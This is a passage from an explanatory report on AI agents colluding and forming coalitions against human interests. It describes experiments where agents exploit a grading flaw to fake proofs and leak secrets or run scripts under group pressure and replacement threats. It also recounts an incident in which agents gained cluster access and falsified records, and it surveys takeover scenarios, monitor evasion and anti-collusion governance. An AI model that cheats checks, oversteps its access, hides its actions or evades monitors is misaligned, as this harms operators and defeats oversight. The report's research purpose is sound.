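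One agent found a flaw in the grading software that let fake proofs pass. The library shared anything the software accepted, so other agents looking there for ideas found the agent's files and worked out the trick. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used it to mark the remaining 34 problems as solved, according to the technology site tbreak.

tbreak reports how the researchers classified the 100 agents:

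- Nine exploited the flaw and shared templates for doing so.
- Five started honestly but began to cheat under the pressure of being locked out of problems.
- Twenty-four refused to cheat and organised opposition.
- Sixty-two did not notice and kept working on real proofs.

The 14 cheaters were a small minority of the whole group, but they made up 37% of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw. The five that switched to cheating also show how it can spread without changing anyone's view of it, because as others claimed problems with fake proofs, honest agents had fewer left to solve.

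Many agents opposed the cheating. They checked others' proofs, boycotted the cheats and filed complaints. Agents could reach one another only through the board, direct messages and the library, so the opponents had to organise through the same channels that had helped the cheat spread. They also had a tool for reporting bugs or grievances, but Import AI points out that nobody was actively monitoring it. The opposition came too late or had too little power to save the problem set.

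One run can show that both reactions are possible, but not how common they are. The 100 agents could read what the others wrote, so they were not independent tests. If an agent had posted a warning before the first fake proof reached the library, the same group might have produced far fewer cheats. The ratio of 24 opponents to 14 cheats could therefore be quite different in a second run. There was also no comparison run without a shared library, so how much the library contributed is unknown.

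In the July attack, by contrast, hardly any agents considered telling a human, and none did. The DeepMind agents had an explicit instruction not to cheat and a tool for complaints, and they lost problems they might have solved when other agents cheated. The July agents mostly stood to gain from one another's discoveries. Any of these differences, or the use of different models, could explain why the results differed. Repeating the DeepMind test with and without the complaints tool would show whether having the tool makes agents object more.

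### Pressure on an outsider

Groups can also draw in agents that have no history with them. The company AE Studio gave coding agents a broken pricing service to repair and a secret access token to protect. A forum of 24 other agents offered the solution only to agents that posted their token and ran an unfamiliar installation script. In 181 trials, the coding agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time, according to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%.

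The researchers designed the forum to make these demands, so the test measures how easily a group can recruit an outsider, not whether a group would try. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the number of agents, since a single agent that made the same demands in exchange for its help might have been as effective. The news reports do not make clear whether help from the ordinary forum came with any demands.

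Agents were more likely to run the script when told that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of the agents told this, 34% ran it, compared with 19% of those that received no such threat. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that in another 49 runs, where the instructions did not mention the forum, agents still opened it in 80% of runs, but only three posted the token and five ran the script.

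Few agents reported what they had done, but most admitted it when asked. Of the 43 agents that gave away the token, eight told their users unprompted and all 43 admitted it when asked directly. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 told their users unprompted and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals are too large to come from the 181 trials alone, so they probably include other runs.

The averages hide large differences between the nine models. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every demand in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 gave away most of the secrets. Content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so their scores are incomplete.

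### Do models favour their own kind?

If AI models were loyal to copies of themselves, or to AI systems in general, they might cooperate against people even without a reward. Cahyono's experiments offer some indirect evidence on this. In 90 runs where the reward continued, he replaced one colluder with a fresh agent of a different model, and collusion returned in 69 of them.

Colluding agents returned to collusion more often with a DeepSeek newcomer than with a newcomer of their own model. GPT-6-Luna colluders did so in 12 of 15 runs with DeepSeek and 15 of 30 with GPT-6-Luna. Gemini colluders did so in all 15 runs with DeepSeek, 13 of 15 with Gemini and 7 of 15 with GPT-6-Luna. The results mostly follow how readily the newcomer's model learns to accept unverified work, and DeepSeek learns fastest.

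This is a weak test of loyalty, however, because the agents did not know which model their partner used. The newcomer kept its predecessor's name, so an agent could have recognised a copy of itself only by its writing style.

Similar models may also cooperate well without favouring one another. Cahyono cites a 2026 study by Aharon and colleagues in which models that could not communicate were more likely to make matching choices if they came from the same family. This helps them coordinate, but it can result from similar reasoning alone.

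A direct test of favouritism would give an agent an opportunity to help or harm another and change only what it believed about the other's identity. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a set-up that could be used this way. The test puts one model in charge of getting work out of another agent, called Atlas, without asking it to apply pressure. Any pressure it does apply is ranked on a nine-step scale, from reframing the task to threatening Atlas's existence. If the model consistently went easier on Atlas when it believed Atlas was its own copy, that would suggest favouritism. Gentle treatment of Atlas in general would not, since the model might treat a human worker the same way.

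### Rewards, models and time

The experiments differ in how much of the rule-breaking the researchers supplied:

| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| *Colosseum*, with instruction | A private channel and a selfish goal | Ways to pursue the goal |
| *Colosseum*, without instruction | A private channel | Possibly a small advantage for the pair |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | A tool for colluding, described as unfair | The decision to use it |
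| AE Studio | A group that demanded a secret | The decision to give in |
| Shi and colleagues | A reward that conflicted with the rule | The idea of breaking the rule, and sometimes an agreement |
| DeepMind | Hard problems and a shared library | The cheat, its spread and the opposition |

The last two experiments are the most relevant to groups that nobody has told to misbehave. In both, agents broke a rule that would have kept them from succeeding at an assigned task, as the July agents did. None of these agents needed a hostile aim to break the rule, and changing the reward or making the rule workable sometimes restored good behaviour.

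Differences between models are large, but they do not explain all of the variation in agents' behaviour. The DeepMind agents all had the same weights, yet some cheated while others organised against them. What an agent had read, and when, apparently mattered as much as which model it used. As in the naming game, testing one copy alone would not have predicted what the group did.

Problems can also take time to appear. In another experiment, researchers ran eight virtual worlds of ten agents each for 16 days and tried to deceive the agents with malicious instructions and false information. According to Techno-Science's *Estes agentes de IA detectam a armadilha… e ainda assim caem nela*, some agents saved a malicious web address in their memory and consulted it again about 46 hours later, so a check just after the attack could have missed the danger.

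The closest thing to a test of settlement was an informal experiment in the video game Minecraft. Researchers from Y Combinator and Olam Labs told 50 agents, apparently all GPT-6.1 Sol, to build a thriving civilisation in three hours. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the group abandoned many of its early plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. The survivors then became cautious and bureaucratic. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

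## How could an AI coalition act against human interests?

An AI coalition could act against human interests by taking resources that people need, making agreements that leave people out, making people dependent on a project they can no longer stop, or serving a few people against everyone else. The AI systems could do any of this without wanting to hurt anyone. Nobody has documented a coalition doing any of it on a large scale, so the case rests mostly on arguments and scenarios. The nearest thing to evidence is the attack of July 2026, and observers disagree about what it implies.

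### Four paths

A coalition's growth alone could take resources that people need. If its factories covered a thousandth of Earth's land and doubled in area every year, they would cover about 6% after six years, which many people might tolerate, and all of it after ten. To get that far, the coalition would need an open-ended goal, machines that can repair and copy themselves without human supplies, and enough legal or physical power to keep the land. People could stop it if, for example, they still made its computer chips, or if courts and police could enforce property rights against it. The same growth might do no harm on asteroids that nobody else was using.

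AI systems could also divide a resource among themselves without asking the people who have a stake in it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers set rules for claiming African land without any African representatives present. Two companies' AI-run fleets could similarly divide the Moon's ice before any settlers arrived. The fleets would need control of the ice and some reason to trust each other, and people would have to be unaware of the deal or unable to reverse it. The plan would fail if one fleet told its company in time, or if the mining depended on something that people could withhold.

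A country can come to depend on an AI coalition through a series of sensible purchases. Suppose a network of solar satellites run by AI agents supplies 60% of a country's electricity, so cheaply that the old power stations close. If new ones would take eight years to build, the country cannot switch off the satellites even if the agents start to ignore its instructions. This can happen only if the project supplies something essential and the alternatives disappear while people still trust it. Spare power stations would prevent it, and so would a second network, but only if its agents did not side with those of the first.

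Finally, AI systems could help a small group of people dominate everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and these people can refuse. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, warns that rulers with fully loyal AI systems could ignore the law, the public and even their former allies. The AI systems would have to obey the group, do enough of the work to replace the people who might refuse, and face no comparable opposing AI systems. Making AI systems more obedient therefore increases this danger, although it helps against the others. The group would fail if many people shared control of the systems, or if the systems jointly refused its orders.

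### What could humanity bargain for?

A small calculation shows why it matters to people whether AI systems can do well without them. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, and humanity, treated as a single party, can secure these invented amounts of something they all want:

| Who works together | Amount they secure |
|---|---|
| A, B or humanity alone | 10 each |
| A and B | 80 |
| Humanity and either AI | 50 |
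| All three | 100 |

The three do best by working together, which gives them 100 to divide. An equal split would give each 33.3. A and B would have 66.7 between them, less than the 80 they could have if they left humanity out.

A division is stable if no party or pair could do better by leaving. Economists call the set of such divisions the core. Here, humanity must get at least the 10 it could secure alone. A and B must get at least 80 between them, so humanity can get at most 100 − 80 = 20, which is what it adds to the AIs' coalition. Giving 40 to each AI and 20 to humanity is stable, and so is giving 45 to each AI and 10 to humanity.

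The Shapley value, a well-known standard of fairness, would give humanity slightly more than it could keep. It gives each party the average of what that party adds, over every order in which the parties could join. Humanity adds 10 if it joins first, 40 if it joins second and 20 if it joins last, for an average of 23.3. The AIs would share the remaining 76.7, so they would gain by leaving, since they could get 80 without humanity.

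Changing the numbers moves humanity's share a great deal:

| Change to the example | Humanity's share in a stable division |
|---|---|
| None | 10 to 20 |
| The AIs together secure 95, and humanity alone secures 0 | 0 to 5 |
| The AIs cannot rely on each other, so together they secure only 20 | 10 to 80 |
| Humanity and either AI secure 60 | Exactly 20 |
| Humanity and either AI secure 70 | No division is stable |

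When the AIs can reach 95 without humanity, humanity can get at most 5 because it has so little left to add, even if the AIs have not become any more hostile. When the AIs cannot rely on each other, humanity can get as much as 80.

Better partnerships between people and a single AI help humanity only up to a point. If such a pair can secure 60, humanity gets at least 20 in any stable division. If the pair can secure 70, no division among the three parties is stable, because some pair could always do better by leaving. Humanity might then end up in the winning pair or be left out.

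The example leaves out most of what protects people today. AI systems own nothing, and people control the electricity and chips they run on, so A and B would gain almost nothing by leaving. Laws could forbid them to leave or let courts take back what they gained. Loyalty to its principal could also lead A or B to refuse a better offer.

Even a little concern for people could keep the AIs from leaving. Suppose each AI values a unit held by humans 30% as much as a unit of its own. An equal split is then worth 33.3 + 0.3 × 33.3 = 43.3 to each AI. If the AIs leave and share their 80 equally, each gets 40, and humanity's 10 adds 3, for a total of 43. They would therefore stay.

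### Could AI systems no smarter than people win?

The calculation assumes that AI systems could gain a lot without human help. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that they could defeat all of humanity, even without superhuman intelligence.

Karnofsky supposes that an AI able to do any job a person could do remotely from a computer arrives around 2036. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running one copy. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the machines that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more machines and find ways to run more copies on each machine.

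People could still switch the machines off, so the AI copies would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that they could persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, make a data centre appear to be doing its usual work, or reach a deal with a government. He compares them to a population on the verge of revolt, which mostly avoids attacking until it sees a real chance of winning. He thinks a balance of power among companies would not help if their AI systems cooperated against people.

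Karnofsky sets aside the question of why AI systems would want to do this and assumes that they can coordinate. Critics have focused on that assumption. Whatever allowed AI systems from different companies to trust one another, such as a way to read each other's code, would probably also help the companies check them. A company can usually examine its own AI more closely than another company's AI can. And if the AI systems plotted by email, an investigator could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. The agents in the July attack would have been easy to infiltrate because they could post under one another's names and often took orders from strangers.

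Another objection is that AI systems would need robots to sustain themselves by running power stations, driving trucks and building more robots. One critic estimated that they would need at least many thousands of human-like robots, and that a million would probably be enough. Defenders of the argument reply that the AI systems could run on existing chips and salvaged parts for decades while they rebuilt.

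Waiting for a good moment to act is also risky for the coalition, because people keep building new AI systems. A new system with different aims might strike first or expose the plan.

These objections are strong against an early uprising by software that controls few machines, but weaker if people themselves build the robots for profit. Karnofsky expects AI systems to get most of their numbers and power from people in this way.

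### Scenarios in which AI systems make a deal

In both endings of AI 2027, AI systems take part in a deal. In one, the United States slows down and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. China's AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It is also weaker, so the United States offers it some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

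In the other ending of AI 2027, the race continues and both countries' AI systems are misaligned. Their goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other against people. Each persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both gain control of armies and factories. By the end of 2028, the factories are making a million robots a month. The two systems then propose a peace treaty that would replace them both with Consensus-1, a successor they design together. Officials believe that it wants both countries to flourish, but it serves the aims of the two systems. People become dependent on it and keep granting it land. In 2030, when people are in its way, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons and expands into space.

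*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from AI Futures Project, ends with people surviving. An American AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then allies with China's leading AI, later called Deep-2. After the US government orders it shut down, Agent-4 spreads copies of itself around the world, and more than a dozen governments start to use it. The two AI systems gain control of many weapons but put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. They therefore approach Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States, and offer to leave Earth alone if they can share the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 each get a quarter, with Elara-3 receiving its share on behalf of the United States and its allies.

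This bargain is bad for people. The two misaligned systems get 75%, although if their alternative was a 10% chance of winning everything, they should have preferred any certain share above about 10%. The AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and would rather have a small, certain share than risk losing everything. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House. The other two systems hide the division of space from their host governments, and the authoritarian governments among these later lose power.

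The AI systems deal with one another in these stories because the writers make several assumptions:

- Each system has lasting aims that more resources would serve.
- Their aims are compatible enough to divide the gains. Agent-4 and Deep-2, for example, care little about Earth.
- A war would be costly, and no system can be sure of winning one alone.
- They can negotiate without anyone stopping them.
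- They can build a successor that will keep the agreement, and check it better than people can.

The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, since nobody can yet verify what a large neural network will do in new situations. Even in the later scenario, the AI systems are not certain that Consensus-1 will honour their deal. Until it is ready, they rely on cruder methods. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Manufacturing enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes most of a year. During that time people have a good deal of leverage, because inspectors are in the data centres.

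Consensus-1 appears in both scenarios, but this is weak evidence that AI systems would build something like it, because the later scenario's writer borrowed the idea from AI 2027 after two other endings ran into problems. The writer says the similarity may reflect a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out.

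### Why AI systems might not unite against people

AI systems may have good reason to distrust one another. An AI that betrays its principal shows its partner that it breaks promises when it gains by doing so. Defeating humanity would also remove a third party that could help either AI if the other betrayed it. An AI that is slightly weaker than its partner may be safer while people still have power, because it can side with them if the partner attacks. States have often joined weaker neighbours against a stronger one for the same reason.

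Some AI systems may side with people from the start. Every company wants its AI to serve the company, and will use other AI systems to watch for disloyalty. AI systems will therefore probably be loyal to different firms and governments rather than united by a common cause. This would make a general uprising less likely, although the firms and governments may themselves harm outsiders.

According to the AI Futures Project, loyal AI systems would have two advantages in a conflict. They would not need to maintain a false story about themselves, and people could give them more computing power. Disloyal systems would have the advantage of being able to use methods that harm people and to act without asking permission. In Google DeepMind's test with mathematical conjectures, some agents cheated, and a larger number organised against the cheating but had no power to stop it.

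*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that the July attack was a real test of the hope that friendly AIs would act as defenders, and that they failed it. But the test was not very fair, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model with the same interest in the outcome, and nobody had told any of them to guard against the others. A better test would include agents that run on different models and have a clear duty to report an attack.

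AI systems could gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. If AI systems become more capable gradually, there may be a long period in which they cannot defeat people but can gain a great deal from trade, because people own the land, mines and power stations and know how to run them. Habits and laws that form during this period might last. But as in the three-party example, humanity can earn by trade only what it adds. If robots eventually do everything more cheaply than people, AI systems will have less to gain from trade, and may value the land that feeds people more than anything people produce. People would then depend on their property rights and on the AI systems' goodwill.

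AI systems might also cooperate because they share aims that are good for people. If developers succeed in training a model to be helpful, a million instances could form a coalition to prevent blackouts or cure a disease, and could resist an agent that tried to divert them. But the instances would also share any mistake in their training, and as the naming game showed, tests of single instances might not reveal how the group would behave.

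### Does the size of space make peace cheaper?

Space is so large that AI systems could leave Earth to people and lose almost nothing. An AI that wanted as much sunlight as possible would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's output by leaving Earth its share. AI systems would also lose little by waiting, since a ten-year delay would add only 0.005% to the 200,000 years that a probe at half the speed of light needs to cross the galaxy. The American AI in AI 2027 reasons similarly. It prefers reliability to speed because starting a few years later loses it only a tiny part of what it could eventually reach.

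These figures change if a rival is also expanding. If industry doubles every year, an AI that waits ten years while its rival grows will face an opponent about 1,000 times its size. Rivals could therefore fight over launch sites, chip factories and the nearest asteroids even if there is more than enough for everyone farther out. As with the race for unclaimed stars, they would have the best chance of agreeing on a division before either had a decisive lead.

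Large stakes also make people more threatening to an ambitious AI. Suppose an AI wants all the Sun's energy and sees a one-in-a-million chance that people will one day stop it. The expected loss is a millionth of the Sun's output, about 2,000 times the energy it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. The AI might therefore be willing to spare Earth but not to let people keep nuclear weapons or build a rival AI.

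But attacking people would also be risky. If an attack had a 1% chance of failing and ending the AI's project, it would be a far greater danger to the project than the people it was meant to remove. Peace therefore depends more on whether the AI considers it riskier to fight people or to live alongside them than on how much room there is. A deal could make living alongside people the safer option if it reduced their reasons to interfere. It would also need to leave people strong enough to make betrayal risky, or the AI could break the deal once it no longer feared them.

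### What does the July attack imply?

Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, helped investigate the July attack and regards it as a serious warning. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as writing that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is describing how far the agents' behaviour went, not the probability of a takeover, and she gives no scale that others could use to check the figure.

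Cotra does describe a route from such an incident to a takeover:

1. Agents set up a hidden group of copies that keeps running inside an AI company.
2. The group brings in newer and more capable models, and tries to make them loyal to it.
3. It weakens the security and monitoring systems that could reveal it.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI systems, until the group controls how the company develops new ones.
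5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, which makes it possible to seize power by force.

She wrote in late August 2026 that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, but she gave no date for the other steps. She pointed out that the July agents made little effort to hide from people because they were worried about an automatic scorer instead. But the methods they developed for falsifying records could also deceive an investigator, so a later group might leave much less evidence.

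The agents also came closer to the first step than their attack on Hugging Face alone suggests. Between 13 and 19 July, they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to Platformer's account of the company's technical report. The outside investigators had no data from those days, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. No independent account of this part of the incident has been published.

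Anthropic's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei share Cotra's concern. Clark, a co-founder, worries that AI systems coordinate better than people and act much faster. Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in September that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that his warning drew new attention in November, when outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority and several other organisations. Investigators found technical faults, and officials and the companies reported no evidence of malicious activity.

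Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that the agents were not rebelling. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, which it says the July agents lacked. They went to extraordinary lengths to complete tasks that were often impossible, whereas real agents, in the essay's view, would have questioned the tasks or tried to break out to be free. The essay attributes the agents' sacrifices to their training in teamwork. Because instances of the same model joined the attack in some runs and refused in others, it treats the refusals as statistical variation rather than principle. It still calls the incident potentially terrifying, because powerful tools can cause a catastrophe while pursuing a goal that people gave them.

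Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The agents mostly kept to their assigned goal, and no one has shown that they wanted anything beyond the test. But an agent could have goals of its own without wanting freedom, and people, who have goals of their own, may also refuse an order in one situation and obey it in another. Cotra's route also doesn't clearly require agents to invent their own goals. Agents might set up a hidden group of copies because it helped them score well, and then protect the group for the same reason.

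Other critics blame OpenAI. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomy and intent helps the company avoid responsibility while making its products seem extremely powerful. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, likewise thinks that many observers accepted the industry's version too readily. OpenAI itself concluded that both its security and the training of its models had failed. These explanations are compatible, because better isolation would probably have stopped the attack but would not have changed what the agents tried to do when they found a gap.

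In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, an essay produced with AI assistance, the writer Venkatesh Rao finds no evidence that the agents in the incident invented an ultimate goal of their own, clear evidence that they made their own plans, and some evidence that they organised themselves. He criticises alarmed readers for treating planning as proof of a drive for power, and sceptics for treating the lack of a new goal as proof that the incident was ordinary hacking.

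Experiments could narrow the disagreement. For example, researchers could give agents a way to keep running after submitting their answers, when doing so could not improve anyone's score. If agents used it and hid this from the researchers, that would greatly strengthen the case that they can develop aims beyond their tasks. If they used it only when it helped with a test, Social Europe's account of the July agents would look more accurate, though a company would still need to keep such agents away from its servers.

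## How can cooperation among AI systems be kept answerable to people?

People can keep cooperation among AI systems answerable by recording what agents tell one another, limiting what a group of agents may decide alone, and giving some members a reason to report the others. Most of these measures come from institutions designed for people, who remember punishment and cannot copy themselves. Researchers have tried few of these measures on AI agents.

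### Cutting communication or recording it

An operator that worries about collusion could stop its agents from writing to one another. This would make it harder for them to agree on a plan or share ways to cheat, but they would also lose the benefits of teamwork, such as the exchange of ideas in OpenAI's mathematical project. The agents might also get around the ban. In July 2026, OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but they turned a service for installing software into a message board.

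According to The Indian Express, the Google DeepMind researchers whose agents cheated on mathematical conjectures instead recommend that operators offer agents channels that are attractive to use and easy to audit. They argue that agents without a legitimate channel will set up one that nobody monitors. Their own test supports part of this argument, because the shared library that spread the fake proofs also let other agents inspect them and raise the alarm. The Next Web adds that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

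It is less certain that open channels keep agents from building hidden ones. The DeepMind agents had open channels from the start, so their behaviour is not evidence of what they would have done without such channels. Training had sometimes rewarded the OpenAI agents for using improvised channels, so agents without that history might accept a ban.

A record also helps only if someone reads it and can act on it. Nobody checked the DeepMind agents' complaints during the run. Import AI notes that the agents opposed to the cheating had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise a cheat. A delay might also have helped. The cheats used up the remaining problems in 27 minutes. If the library had held each proof for an hour while someone checked it, fewer agents would have learned the trick, though honest results would also have been held for an hour.

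*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes, as a design hypothesis, a similar filter for groups of AI systems that share a memory. A private note would enter the shared memory only with a record of its origin and of any disagreement, and a person or an agreed procedure would settle disputes.

### Lessons from shared water and forests

The DeepMind researchers also recommend graduated sanctions and rules that the agents help to make. Both ideas come from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. Ostrom, in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, recounts that she looked for specific rules that successful groups had in common, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. She found broader regularities instead, including these:

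- Everyone knows who may use the resource.
- Most of the people whom a rule affects can help to change it.
- The monitors are users themselves, or answer to the users.
- Penalties start very low and rise if someone keeps breaking the rules.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.

Other researchers later examined more than 100 studies of such groups, and two-thirds supported the pattern. In Nepal, farmers who ran their own irrigation systems kept them in better repair and grew more rice than farmers on government-run systems.

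Laboratory experiments suggest that it matters who chooses the penalties. Ostrom and her colleagues gave groups of eight people a shared resource, which they overused. When members could pay to fine one another, they used the resource better but spent so much on fines that their net returns fell. Groups that could talk first and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible return. In a similar game in Colombia, villagers who could talk but had no rule took less from a forest than villagers under an outside rule with a one-in-16 chance of inspection.

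Ostrom's farmers governed a resource for themselves, whereas most of the people who need protection from a group of AI agents are outside it. A price-fixing cartel also needs clear membership, monitors and penalties for members that break the agreement. Institutions that help agents govern themselves could therefore help them collude, unless people keep the final say and write the rules that protect outsiders. But the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work stresses that people are more likely to break rules that outsiders impose, and that insiders make better monitors. As a compromise, agents could watch one another, as DeepMind's did, and report to a person who can intervene.

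AI agents may also be less willing than people to give up their own resources for enforcement. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, report that reasoning language models became free-riders in public goods games, where every player benefits from a common pot whether or not they contribute to it.

### Punishing an agent that forgets or multiplies

In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) designs rules for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Johnson points out that many agents retain nothing between interactions, so a past warning won't deter them. Software can still limit the damage by blocking votes from an agent that has lost its voting rights, even though the agent may not remember losing them. Johnson would also notify the operator of a persistent offender, since the operator can remember the offenses and repair the agent. Johnson would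 temporarily quarantine an agent that makes random errors, because it is more likely to be broken than hostile.

Copying weakens penalties further. If an agent can come back under a new name, a penalty can cost it no more than the new name does:

effective penalty = min(*F*, *c*)

Here *F* is the official penalty and *c* is what an agent loses by starting again under a new identity. Suppose a banned agent would lose 100 points of future income, but only 5 if it started again. Even if the operator catches every offence, the ban deters only offences that gain the agent less than 5 points. The operator can raise *c* by making newcomers wait before they vote or take valuable work, though this also holds back honest newcomers.

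Johnson gives newcomers a small vote but acknowledges that many of them together could still outvote established agents, because new identities cost almost nothing. If each newcomer had a tenth of a vote, 1,000 new copies would match 100 established agents. Johnson therefore suggests limiting the number of new identities and making operators pay to register them.

In a simulation with 100 agents, 82.6% of the entries that Johnson's system accepted were sound, compared with 79.1% under simple majority voting. With more troublesome agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Hiding votes until everyone had voted contributed most to the improvement. The simulation never used the sanctions, so it did not test whether they work.

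### Measures from the fight against cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts human measures against collusion into five groups and proposes AI versions of each. The paper is mainly conceptual and does not test the proposals.

Sanctions make collusion unprofitable. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros for coordinating prices. The operator of an AI group could lower an agent's score, take away its tools or exclude it from valuable work. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average brought collusion among pricing programs close to zero. But the researchers had built the penalty into the programs' learning rule. An agent that has finished learning would need some other reason to respond to a penalty. Harsh penalties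 could also make agents avoid cooperation that people want.

A leniency policy rewards the first member to report a cartel. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros this way. The policy works because each member fears that another will report first. Suppose two agents gain 5 points each if they collude and neither reports. If only one reports, it gets 6 and its partner gets −10. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so its expected score is −2. Each agent therefore does better by reporting, whatever its partner does.

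Two copies of one model might still stay silent, if they reason from their likeness as in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. When they make the same choice with probability *q*, silence has the higher expected score if

5*q* − 10(1 − *q*) > −2*q* + 6(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above about 70%. An operator could lower *q* by pairing agents that run on different models. Rewards also invite false reports, and agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect them. The DeepMind opponents complained without any reward, so a complaints line that somebody reads may be a cheaper place to start.

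Monitoring combines logs of messages, actions and memory with random audits. It works poorly when offences are rare. Suppose agents have a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are collusive, and a monitor flags 90% of the collusive exchanges and 1% of the innocent ones. It will raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Agents may also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and Idowu and colleagues say experiments have already shown that this is possible. An auditor could replay an episode without the messages to see whether the agents still act together, but copies of one model may do so simply because they respond to situations in similar ways.

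Some market designs make collusion harder to sustain. Sealed bids, for example, let a cartel member undercut the others without immediate detection. An operator could also delay what agents learn about their rivals, or keep bringing in new participants. The pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues fit this idea, since sellers colluded less when one had poor market data. But these restrictions suit rivals better than teammates such as lunar rovers, which may collide if they cannot see one another's plans.

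A company could govern its agents by separating the team that improves them from the team that looks for collusion. It could also replace agents regularly, expand their use in stages from simulations to real work, and make sure that a person can always stop the system. These steps slow the work down, and some developers may move to places with looser rules. Replacing agents may also fail to end a bad habit, as it often did in Cahyono's experiments while the habit was still rewarded.

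Each measure runs into different trouble with AI agents:

| Measure | Identical copies | Uncertain identity | Agents that do not care about penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Punishing one leaves the same tendency in the rest | The offender returns under a new name | No deterrence, though exclusion limits the damage |
| Leniency | Copies may all stay silent | A reset agent escapes the punishment that makes reporting attractive | Immunity has no value to them |
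| Monitoring | Thinking alike can look like collusion, and an overseer of the same model may share the fault | Nobody can connect an agent's past offences | Works if someone acts on the alarms |
| Market design | Copies may make matching choices without a signal | One operator can pose as several competitors | Can work, by removing information or opportunities |
| Governance | Small trials may miss faults that only large groups show | Rules can apply to the operator instead | Works while people can stop the machines |

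If agents ignore penalties, people have to rely on limiting what the agents can do. Penalties make more sense for operators, which have bank accounts and legal identities. Even then, a court would have to decide how to divide the blame among the company that developed the model, the one that deployed it and the platform where the agents met.

### Would different AI systems keep one another honest?

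The researcher K. Eric Drexler hopes to prevent collusion among AI systems by choosing which ones to use. His technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* treats advanced AI as a set of services that perform tasks, rather than the usual single agent with its own aims. Someone who needs a rocket could ask several systems for designs and others to find faults in them. If these systems had different training, worked on narrow tasks and gained by exposing one another's errors, they could conspire only if many of them saw a common opportunity and kept quiet about it. Drexler stresses that his argument does not assume any limit on the systems' intelligence.

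The number of systems helps only if they fail independently. Suppose ten reviewers would each conceal a dangerous flaw with probability 0.5. If their choices are independent, all ten conceal it about once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that similar training has given all ten the same hidden aim. The chance that nobody speaks up becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.051

More reviewers of the same kind could never bring it below 5%.

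Different companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so their models could plausibly share a flaw. Systems with different jobs might also share an interest in more resources or less supervision, and might see that they would all gain by staying silent, even though the operator had set them up as rivals. Lee's pricing experiments suggest that using different companies' models does not reliably prevent collusion.

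Narrow tasks can also hide a plot from agents that would have reported it. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that got past safeguards by splitting a campaign among several sub-agents. An agent that sees only a harmless-looking part has little reason to object. Drexler's reviewers would need enough context to recognise that the whole plan is dangerous, but that context would also give them more to conspire about. Variety can also cause everyday problems, because agents with different training may clash over conventions, as the two driving models did.

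### Giving AI systems something to lose

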